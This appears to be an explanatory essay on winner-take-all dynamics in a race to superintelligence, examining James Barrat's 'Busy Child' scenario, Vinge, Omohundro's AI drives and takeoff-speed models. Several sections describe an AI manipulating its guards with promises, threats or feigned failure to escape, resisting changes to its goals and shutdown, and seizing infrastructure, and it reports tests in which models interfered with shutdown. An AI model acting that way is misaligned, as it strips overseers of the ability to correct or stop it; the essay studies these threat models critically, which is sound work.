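# Winner-take-all dynamics in an AI race and the "Busy Child" scenario

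## What an AI race is and what the racers hope to win

An AI race is a competition between companies, or between states, to reach some level of AI ability first, in which each competitor sets its pace by the pace of the others. People use the phrase loosely, for competition over chatbots, chips and national prestige. The race that worries safety researchers most is the one to superintelligence. They fear that whoever reaches it first may win everything, and that competitors who believe this will neglect safety in order to be first.

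Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The word recently gained a second use in the United States. On 29 September, the Trump administration announced an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Read literally, the new term covers all AI, including spam filters. Federal agencies have followed the order unevenly, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). AI developers still typically use the word to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and only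 that sense matters for the race.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The usual explanation of why it matters who wins the race goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human ability would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The term now covers any rapid growth in AI ability that results from AI improving AI.

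Good's argument implies that machines would design better machines, but not how quickly. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress could be slow or level off even if his premises are true. He was wrong about the date. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* reproduces a passage in which he predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

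Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him tend to drop that condition. James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* restores it, along with the opening claim of Good's paper that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Barrat is a documentary film-maker whose 2013 book *Our Final Invention* tells the story of the "Busy Child", a machine that improves itself and gets loose. Good's longtime assistant told Barrat that Good later changed his mind. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which Barrat's book quotes, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

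Part of the premise now describes ordinary practice at AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei is well placed to see this, and his account is evidence of a feedback loop, though it doesn't establish how far the loop can run.

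### When the winner takes all

In a winner-take-all contest, the first to finish gets all or nearly all of the prize, however small the margin. Three more familiar situations look similar but differ in important ways.

An ordinary first-mover advantage gives the pioneer customers, experience and a reputation, but followers can still profit and sometimes overtake it. A patent race has a single winner. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, and Bell got the patent. But the law that creates this prize limits it to one invention and a fixed number of years, and requires the winner to publish the design, so losers can try to work around it. A firm can also come to dominate a market without having been first. Google's search engine arrived years after several rivals and still took most of the market, initially because it was better and later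 because it was bigger.

The strong claim about superintelligence fits none of these. Its proponents hold that the first developer wins because the machine itself keeps everyone else from catching up. That win would not depend on a patent, and perhaps no court could reverse it.

The way a prize is split strongly affects the incentive to get ahead. In a simple example, two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each has a 50% chance of finishing first. Each can expect to win 50 on average, whether the winner takes all 100 or the winner takes 60 and the loser 40. If one firm raises its chance to 55%, its expected winnings rise by 5, to 55, when the winner takes everything. Under the 60/40 split they rise by only 1, to 0.55 × 60 + 0.45 × 40 = 51. The incentive to get ahead is therefore five times as strong in the winner-take-all case, although the total prize is the same. In general, the gain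 from a slightly better chance of finishing first equals the extra chance multiplied by the difference between the winner's share and the loser's.

Suppose next that a firm gains those five points by skimping on safety investment, which is the time, computing power, money and speed that a developer gives up to make an AI less likely to cause a catastrophe. Say the firm skips a round of tests and, as a result, loses 3 on average from its own accidents. If both firms skip the tests, neither gains on the other and each still loses 3 on average.

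| The firm | Its rival | Firm's expected result, 100/0 split | Firm's expected result, 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests | tests | 50 | 50 |
| skips | tests | 52 | 48 |
| tests | skips | 45 | 49 |
| skips | skips | 47 | 47 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm does better by testing under the 60/40 split and by skipping tests under the 100/0 split. Under the 100/0 split, both firms therefore skip tests and end with 47 each, although both would have had 50 if both had tested. Neither can fix this alone, because a firm that goes back to testing while its rival skips drops to 45. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice, even if all would gain by changing together, as these firms would.

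The example's least realistic feature is that each firm suffers only from its own accidents. The catastrophe that most worries people about superintelligence is loss of control, in which an AI acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop or correct it. Rendall and colleagues think such an AI is more likely to harm people as a by-product of its goals, for instance by consuming resources that humans need, than out of hatred. This damage would also reach the rival firm and everyone who never entered the race.

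Because nobody knows when or if a catastrophe might happen, some models of the race use a hazard, which is the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A steady hazard of 2% a year gives about an 18% chance of catastrophe over ten years. Developers who cut corners raise the hazard, but racing through a dangerous period may also reduce the number of years they are exposed to it. This is one reason the effect of speed on safety is not obvious.

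### Who is racing, and what they say they want

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI lead AI development in the United States. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that all five signed a one-page safety accord at the White House in September 2026, together with the chip-maker Nvidia. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between the two companies for a race-like push towards ever more powerful models.

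Money is the easiest part of the prize to describe. Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf (2026), a critic of the company, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the whole US economy. According to Basu, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its leaked prospectus, where it also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The two valuations could mean that investors expect several firms to share the market, or that they are betting on each firm's chance of winning a much larger prize alone.

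The companies describe aims that go well beyond revenue. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), expects people to be able to do far more with AI than they could with steam engines or electricity. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI commits itself to empowering people broadly and opposes concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, credit commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent such concentration, and add that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. They also say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want shared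 limits on AI so that competition does not leave cautious labs behind.

Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His fears include loss of control, the use of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He describes Anthropic's position as a middle way between abstaining, which would deny people the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which would be reckless. By the autumn of 2026 he had come to favour pacing (holding back so that safety work can keep up) over racing (developing at full speed). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, and the first reason it gives is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

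Meta has put superintelligence into the name of its AI research arm, and Microsoft has set up a team under Mustafa Suleyman to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that serves people, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Rendall and colleagues record that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has written of the importance of accelerating American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, long described its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Musk founded xAI in 2023 to "understand the universe".

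The people who made these statements were also addressing investors, regulators and possible recruits. Karpf makes this point about Amodei, who called for slowing the race while his own company was winning it. The statements are good evidence of what the companies want others to believe, but weaker evidence of what they would do with a decisive lead.

China's best-known developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish many of their models openly, so anyone can download and run them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese business publication in 2024 that his goal was AGI and that keeping a disruptive technology closed gives only temporary protection. Eddie Wu, then Alibaba's chief executive, went further in September 2025 and named superintelligence as the ultimate aim. Giving models away seems inconsistent with a belief that the first developer takes everything, though a company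 can stop publishing at any time.

Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States leads China and will go on leading. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended that the government fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. China's government set itself the goal in 2017 of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, an ambition to lead an industry, with no mention of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who collect the American statements, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors created and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if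 it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. American talk of a race could still lead China to join one if Beijing came to believe that it had to respond.

### From finishing first to winning everything

Amodei's warning about authoritarian states drew a set of questions from Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Lead on which capabilities, he asks, by how much, and for how long? How does a marginal advantage in AI models become military domination, when energy, manufacturing and alliances also count? And if AI grows powerful enough to sweep all of that aside, why assume that the United States would still control it? His questions fall on the joints of the winner-take-all argument, which needs each of these claims:

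1. One developer reaches superintelligence before the others.
2. Its lead, the time by which it is ahead of the next developer, lasts long enough to matter.
3. The lead turns into power, at the extreme into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to allow complete world domination.
4. The developer controls what it has built, so that the developer and not the AI collects the prize.
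5. The prospect of all this leads developers to spend less on safety than they otherwise would.

The claims about the lead, the power and the control concern an event that has not happened, and if any one of them is false, the developer does not win everything. The claim about safety concerns how people behave now, and it requires only that they believe the other three. A firm that mistakes a 60/40 contest for a 100/0 one will skip the same tests as a firm that has judged correctly. Governments may act the same way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

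## The Busy Child: a machine that improves itself and gets loose

The opening chapter of James Barrat's 2013 book turns the winner-take-all argument into a story. A research team reaches superintelligence well before anyone else, and then the team and the rest of humanity lose everything. The book is non-fiction, and Barrat uses the story to illustrate what he thinks is likely unless people prepare very carefully, so it is fair to check its steps.

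### The story

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* begins with an AI that is already improving itself. It runs on a supercomputer at 36.8 petaflops, or 36.8 million billion calculations a second, which Barrat puts at about twice the speed of a human brain. The AI corrects its own errors, measures its progress on IQ tests, and rewrites the part of its program that governs learning, problem-solving and decision-making. Each rewrite takes a few minutes and makes it 3% more intelligent, and the gains compound.

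In the scenario, scientists build a self-improving AI and call it the Busy Child. During its development, they let it gather a vast amount of human knowledge from the internet. Then, expecting an intelligence explosion, they disconnect it from every network. They watch on a terminal as its intelligence passes human level, then ten times that level, then a hundred times. After two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human and still improving.

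The scientists only now wonder whether it is too late to make the machine friendly, which hadn't seemed necessary while it looked harmless. Barrat thinks it probably is too late, because the machine wouldn't let anyone change its program unless it was certain the change would help it reach its goals. It also needs energy and other resources, and it can achieve nothing if someone switches it off, so it looks for a way to escape.

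The Busy Child can reach the outside world only through the people guarding it. Barrat imagines it promising them riches, longer lives and protection from danger, and supposes it might also make threats or pretend to have failed. In one minute it does more thinking than a brilliant person could do in many lifetimes, so it has plenty of time to work out what will persuade them. The guards have to resist every attempt, because a single success would let it escape.

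Once free, the AI copies itself onto other computers, takes control of essential services such as electricity and water, and uses that control to get whatever it needs to act in the physical world. In Barrat's ending, self-replicating microscopic machines convert the planet into raw material for computers or spacecraft, and the heat they give off kills anyone they have not already taken apart. The AI feels no hatred, and Barrat compares it to people who plough up the dens of field mice without disliking the mice.

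### What 3% a step amounts to

A 3% gain per rewrite compounds, so after *n* rewrites the machine's ability is 1.03ⁿ times its starting level. A thousandfold gain therefore takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln 1.03, or about 234 rewrites. Over two days (2,880 minutes), that is one rewrite every 12 minutes or so, and ability doubles roughly every five hours. Barrat's figures are consistent with one another, provided that every rewrite yields the same 3% gain.

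The outcome depends mostly on that proviso. In every case in the table below, the machine starts at human level and its first rewrite takes about 12 minutes, but the cases differ in what happens afterwards.

| What each rewrite adds | Ability after two days | Time to reach 1,000 times human ability |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of current ability (Barrat's story) | 1,000 times human | 2 days |
| 3% of current ability, but each rewrite takes 1% longer than the last | 36 times human | 8 days |
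| 3% of the starting ability | 8 times human | about 9 months |
| 3% at first, then a percentage that shrinks by a hundredth each time (3%, 2.97%, 2.94% and so on) | 15 times human | never: it levels off just below 20 times |

The machine improves itself in every row, and even in the last row it ends up far beyond any human. But only the first two rows look like an explosion. Rewrites could also get faster. If each took 1% less time than the one before, the machine would reach the same level in about 19 hours. Barrat's chapter gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

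It is also unclear what the 3% is a percentage of. IQ scores rank people against one another, with the average at 100 and about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115, so a score of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100, and no score could mean a thousand times the intelligence. Speed is easier to multiply, but it may not be enough. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) separates a mind that is merely fast, which he calls weakly superhuman, from one that is better in kind. He doubts that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time would reach any human insight.

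Barrat makes an arithmetic error at the end of the story. He writes that if his microscopic machines copy themselves every minute and a half, there will be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours. Reaching 68 billion takes 36 doublings, or 54 minutes at that rate. Ten hours fits a copying time of about 1,000 seconds, the figure the engineer Eric Drexler used for a similar example in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The error matters little to the argument, which depends on whether anyone could build such machines at all.

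### Why the machine would want to leave

Barrat took the machine's motives from the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI of any design will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

A machine whose only goal is to win chess games can have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even though survival is not part of its goal. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 games if it keeps running and none if it is switched off, and it estimates a 10% chance of being switched off. That risk lowers its expected total by 100 wins. If it can prevent the switch-off by giving up fewer than 100 wins, a machine that always chooses the action with the most expected wins will do so. For similar reasons, it would seek more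 computing power, which would improve its chess, and protect its goal, since it would win fewer chess games if someone altered it to prefer draughts.

In passages from later chapters that readers have posted on Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, Barrat sorts the drives into efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity, and uses them to explain the Busy Child's behaviour. He suggests that, out of self-preservation, a machine with no natural lifespan might act now against threats a thousand years away, and that it might count people among those threats.

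The psychologist Gary Marcus thought this argument was too hasty. In a New Yorker review that the Oxford Martin School reproduces, he calls Barrat "glib" for presuming that a robot clever enough to play chess might want to build a spaceship. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, showed no sign of seeking resources. But Deep Blue considered only chess moves and could not represent a power switch, let alone act on one, so its behavior is weak evidence about a machine that can plan in the wider world. Marcus himself allowed that machines' goals could change as they became smarter, and he thought Barrat was right to raise the question.

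Later evidence somewhat supports Omohundro. In tests published in 2025 by Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, some of OpenAI's models interfered with a program that was about to shut them down and carried on with a set of mathematics problems. In some runs they did so despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This could be a by-product of training that rewards finishing tasks, rather than the result of any calculation about survival. Either way, the behaviour appeared in models that were nowhere near a thousand times as intelligent as humans.

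Omohundro's definition allows designers to counteract the drives, and he presented his argument as a reason for careful design. Barrat's scientists miss that chance because they think about friendliness only after the intelligence explosion, so the story's ending depends partly on this timing.

Barrat is also inconsistent about how much anyone can predict. He expects a superintelligence to have these drives, yet writes that any behaviour we might attribute to it is "potentially as true as any other". He warns against imagining machines as people just after asking his readers to imagine themselves in the machine's place. A defender could reply that we can predict that a grandmaster will beat a novice even if we can't predict the moves. But that prediction depends on knowing that the grandmaster is trying to win, and the dispute is about what a future AI would be trying to do.

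### The mice and the cats

Barrat introduces the race with an analogy, asking readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. The prisoner could offer the mice a great deal of cheese, but the best offer may be protection from the superintelligence that their enemies, the cats, are no doubt building. This would only be a promise, but Barrat thinks the mice might find it irresistible, since fear of the cats may be why they started building a superintelligence themselves.

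The offer works by changing which risks the mice compare. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that their own machine would turn on them. If there were no cats, that would be an excellent reason to keep the door shut. Now suppose they also think there is a 50% chance that the cats will release a hostile machine, and that only a free machine of their own could stop it. Keeping the door shut then carries a 50% chance of ruin, and opening it carries a 30% chance. Mice who trust both numbers will release a machine that they think has almost a one-in-three chance of destroying them. The cats can reason in the same way about the mice. The mice may also get their estimate of the danger from the imprisoned machine, since it may know more about the cats than any other adviser, but it benefits if they believe the danger is high.

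Barrat's mice take their risk out of fear, unlike a firm that skips safety tests out of ambition to win a prize. They would take it even if victory brought them nothing, so shrinking the prize is less likely to stop the race. Barrat applies the argument to human governments. He suggests the machine might persuade nation X that the world would be better off under its rule than under nation Y's, and then ask how X can be sure that Y doesn't also think it has won. He thinks a treaty between the two would be little help, because the machine has become a greater danger to both than either is to the other.

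Barrat states the winner-take-all claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI) bluntly: "whomever controls ASI controls the world". In the next sentence he doubts that anyone can control it. If he is right on both counts, the race will have no human winner. In a later passage on the Goodreads page he says that "the winner won't take all", and that the first to finish will merely be the first to confront the Busy Child. He reports there that Vinge compared the contest to mutually assured destruction, the cold-war standoff in which each side could annihilate the other. Barrat thinks the AI race lacks the restraints of that standoff, because nobody will know who is ahead and everyone will assume that somebody else is.

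Barrat accepts that one project could get far ahead and that its lead could turn into overwhelming power, but he doubts that the developer would hold that power. Mice who were certain that no one could control a superintelligence would gain nothing by releasing theirs, because it would be as dangerous to them as the cats' machine. They have a reason to race only if they think they might be able to control it, or would at least do better at controlling it than the cats.

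In his 2025 article *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, Barrat still argued that whoever first builds AGI could dominate global industries and set the rules for everyone else. He also still warned that a superintelligence might use up the planet's resources on its assigned task and leave nothing for people. The article summarises his second book on AI, *The Intelligence Explosion*. According to the Publishers Weekly review of the book, he argues that today's AI could eventually give rise to a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent" than humans, a possibility he had already raised in 2013.

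### What Barrat owes to Vernor Vinge

The Busy Child's name and story are Barrat's, though the story follows an older argument so closely that it could be mistaken for Vinge's. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* lists no novel or collection of his titled "The Busy Child".

In an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence was coming and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Drexler had proposed that people could use such machines safely by confining them physically or by building rules into them. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He compared it to being locked in your house with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. One minute of their time would be almost two years of yours. Over years of your own time, he argued, you could surely come up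 with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free.

Vinge expected commercial competition to defeat the rules. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competitors would favour the more dangerous kind. This is an early statement of the idea that safety reduces performance and that competitors will not accept the loss. Vinge offers it as an opinion, with no evidence about how much the rules would reduce a machine's ability. It may not hold for every kind of safety, since customers also pay for machines that reliably do as they are told.

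Vinge also doubted that legal bans would work. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures someone else gets it first. He believed progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. This is too sweeping as a general rule, because governments have held back some technologies, such as human cloning. However, superintelligence might offer a military advantage, which human cloning never did.

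Barrat's mice and their prisoner play the same roles as Vinge's slow masters and their fast captive. Barrat uses Omohundro's work to explain why the captive would want to leave, which Vinge only assumed. He also gives the guards a rival, and so a reason to release the captive deliberately, whereas Vinge's masters let it go by mistake.

The opening of Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is the closest parallel in his fiction to the Busy Child. A small party of archaeologists and programmers at a remote base called the High Lab has found an archive about five billion years old. Determined to be cautious, they follow its recipes to build a computer network. Almost without their noticing, the network becomes far more intelligent than humans. Vinge calls it "the newborn", and by the end each second is as long to it as all the time before. It deceives them through their own cameras and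 messages while it prepares to spread between the stars. When it discovers that some of them are escaping with something that could harm it, it stops waiting and destroys those who remain.

The resemblance is limited. The newborn in Vinge's novel is an ancient power that the explorers revive, while Barrat's scientists build theirs from nothing. In an introduction to a later edition of the novel, the critic John Clute writes of hubristic tampering with a labyrinth that may contain a bad god. No rival expedition is close behind, and the explorers are after secrets that will make their home civilisation rich. In a working note on the passage, Vinge worries about seeming to look down on the pursuit of wealth and mentions a "war version". That suggests an earlier draft with a military motive, which would have brought the novel closer to the mice and the cats.

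### The story beside AI in 2026

The story's hardware is now dated. The Busy Child's computer runs at 36.8 petaflops, slightly above the measured performance of the world's fastest supercomputer when the book came out. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about one petaflop at the reduced precision that AI work tolerates, so about forty of them match the Busy Child's computer on that measure. AI companies now train models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. If Barrat's estimate of the brain's speed is roughly right, these companies passed it long ago, and raw speed was never the main obstacle.

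The Busy Child also grows entirely on that one machine, so every gain has to come from better programming. In an essay reviewing Barrat's book and two other books, Allison Berke points to a different assumption behind fast self-improvement, which is that a human-level AI could use abundant computing power to bootstrap itself into superintelligence. If growth depends on extra computers, the scientists would have slowed the Busy Child down as well as confining it when they disconnected it.

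Companies improve AI mainly by training models, not by rewriting a program line by line. A modern model's abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers that emerge from training, and even its developers struggle to interpret them. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in minutes and help design the next model, but training a substantially better one typically takes weeks or months. Each step is therefore much slower than in Barrat's scenario, though it may also be much larger. A system that doubled in ability every two months would need ten doublings, or twenty months, to match the Busy Child's thousandfold gain. Amodei reports that AI is already speeding up its own development, which makes the feedback loop more credible than it was in 2013 but does not show that it could finish in a weekend.

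Of the scenario's assumptions, isolation has held up worst. Barrat's scientists disconnect their machine from the internet before it becomes dangerous, but companies today take that precaution only during particular tests, if at all. They sell access to their models online, let the models browse the web and run programs, and use them to write company code. A model that already had a network connection would not need to persuade anyone to provide one. The story is therefore too optimistic about isolation, but it is too pessimistic in assuming that nobody else has a comparable machine. Several companies now have models of similar ability, and Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to run. A machine that escaped in 2026 would encounter other capable AIs, some of them used by the people trying to stop it.

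Reviewers at the time were less troubled by these details than by Barrat's confidence. Peter (2014), who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, complained in his review, *Our Final Invention*, that Barrat was not curious enough about why so many AI experts disagreed with him, and so would change few minds. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, was friendlier in his Scientific American review, also titled *Our Final Invention*, where he disclosed that he knew Barrat and that the book cited his work. Baum wasn't sure that AI would be as transformative as Barrat expected, and noted that most AI researchers then dismissed the idea of a takeover. But he argued that even a small chance deserved serious attention, and he rated a major AI event much more probable than a major asteroid impact. This is a better case for the book than Barrat's own claim that catastrophe is likely, because it does not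 depend on every step of the story being right. Baum's main complaint was that Barrat spent only about half a chapter on what anyone could do.

### Other stories about a lone project

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) starts from almost the same premise, but the developers win instead of the AI. He imagines a secretive group called the Omegas, who have read Good and therefore make their AI, Prometheus, extraordinarily good at programming AI systems, while it still lags far behind people at many other tasks. Prometheus redesigns itself repeatedly in a single day. The Omegas keep it confined and use it to make money, then to build a media empire, and finally to gain political power over the world. The developer keeps control of the AI and takes all the gains, which is the outcome Barrat thinks people wrongly expect. Tegmark treats this as one possibility, and elsewhere in the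 book he considers how Prometheus might break out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with Barrat about who wins. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells the story of a company called Galvanic that sets its new AI, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems using an enormous number of chips. The setting is much closer to present practice than Barrat's, because Sable comes from ordinary large-scale training and its makers cannot read most of its reasoning. Sable gets copies of itself out of the company and uses money and human helpers to act in the world, and humanity eventually dies.

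In all three stories, one project gains a lead that nobody else can close. Tegmark's Omegas protect theirs with secrecy, and Barrat's machine gains its lead within two days, before any rival could react. Neither that secrecy nor such a sudden lead would be easy to achieve in an industry where competitors release similar models within months of one another.

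## Why a lead of months might grow or vanish

A lead of a few months matters more the faster AI improves. Suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does, exactly three months later. If ability doubles every year, the leader is always 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as the follower. If ability doubles every month, the leader is always 2³, or 8, times as capable. In general, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

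| Ability doubles every | 1-month lead | 3-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.19 times | 1.41 times |
| 7 months | 1.10 times | 1.35 times | 1.81 times |
| 3.5 months | 1.22 times | 1.81 times | 3.28 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, but for more recent models the figure is about three and a half months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, a developer three months ahead has a model that can handle tasks nearly twice as long as its rival's model. That is a useful advantage but far short of world domination, and a doubled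 time horizon need not double anything else, such as profit or military strength.

Each row of the table assumes a fixed doubling time. If progress accelerates, the doubling time shrinks, and a three-month lead can grow from a factor of 1.19 to a factor of 8 while the follower stays three months behind. There is some evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong signs of acceleration on three of the four measures and attributes this to reasoning models (models that work through a problem in steps before answering).

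More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, published in November 2026. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions are. METR calculated from this record, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of the training run, would suggest a slowdown. However, the data cover only OpenAI's models, tested on its own code. If its rivals sped up by as much, OpenAI is as many months ahead or behind as it was before.

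Followers can also move faster than the leader did, because copying is usually faster than inventing. The copier knows that an advance is possible and can skip the dead ends. A follower that covers known ground twice as fast as the leader first covered it will close a twelve-month gap in twelve months. It can't get ahead by copying alone, so the lead tends to settle at the time a discovery stays secret plus the time a rival needs to reproduce it. If the essentials of each advance leak after one month and copying takes two, the lead settles at three months, whether it started at six months or three years. But if ability is doubling every month by then, a three-month lead still makes the leader eight times as capable as the follower.

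### One project or many

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that one project might find a few deep insights into intelligence and set off the explosion that Good had described. A project nobody had worried about could then leave the rest of the world behind before anyone reacted. People later called this "foom".

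Hanson also expected growth to speed up enormously, perhaps until the economy doubled in weeks or months, but he expected many parties to share in it. He thought intelligence consists of many modest tools and pieces of knowledge. Each project could produce only a small part of them and would have to trade for the rest, as firms do now. The two men disagreed mainly about how lumpy the advances would be and how easily they would pass from one project to another.

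Modern AI partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One general method, the training of large neural networks, now does work that once needed thousands of special-purpose programs, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. But the progress has taken huge amounts of data and money, and several firms have advanced at roughly the same pace, as Hanson would have predicted. Both cared most about the period when AI does most of the research, which is only beginning.

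In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), who later worked at OpenAI, argued that one project could pull ahead even if Hanson's side was right about the pace. He assumed, in the researcher Paul Christiano's slogan, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to dominate the world.

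He judged that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could have conquered them. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years, and technology projects quite often have leads of that size. He used a simple model to explain how a project could keep its lead. Each project either publishes a discovery or hoards it, and works with its own hoard plus everything public. The project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, so it discovers things faster than the runner-up and the gap widens, even if the rest of the world combined discovers more.

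Leaks could erase the lead, but Kokotajlo doubted that they would become ten times as frequent just because research became ten times as fast, since spies and gossiping employees would still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

Kokotajlo later found a flaw in his argument that he thinks all his critics had missed. He explains in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the field produces 30 ideas a year and the leader has hoarded 90 that nobody else has, the leader is three years ahead. If the field speeds up tenfold, to 300 ideas a year, the same 90 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900.

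Kokotajlo illustrates this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The leader gains a little more distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

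One reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo allowed that it might. This fits the formula at the start of this section, in which the ratio of abilities stays the same if the lead and the doubling time both shrink tenfold. On this view, dominance depends on the share of all discoveries that one project makes and keeps, and a general speed-up neither creates a dominant project nor prevents one. Kokotajlo still guesses that having 30% of the strategically relevant research in one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. He offers no calculation for that figure, and he now describes his original argument as wrong.

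### AI that does AI research

A company could most easily reach such a share by having AI that does research better than anyone else's. Anthropic has reported that its contributors now add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes* (2026), a series of rough research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. It is plausible that productivity rose much less than code output, since much of the extra code is presumably work that nobody would have bothered with when code took more effort to write. Rivals also have coding agents, so a company's advantage is only the difference between its own best model and the best one its rivals can build or buy.

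Whether the feedback runs away depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, measures this with the returns to software effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort behind it doubles. Software that is twice as efficient does twice as much AI work on the same chips.

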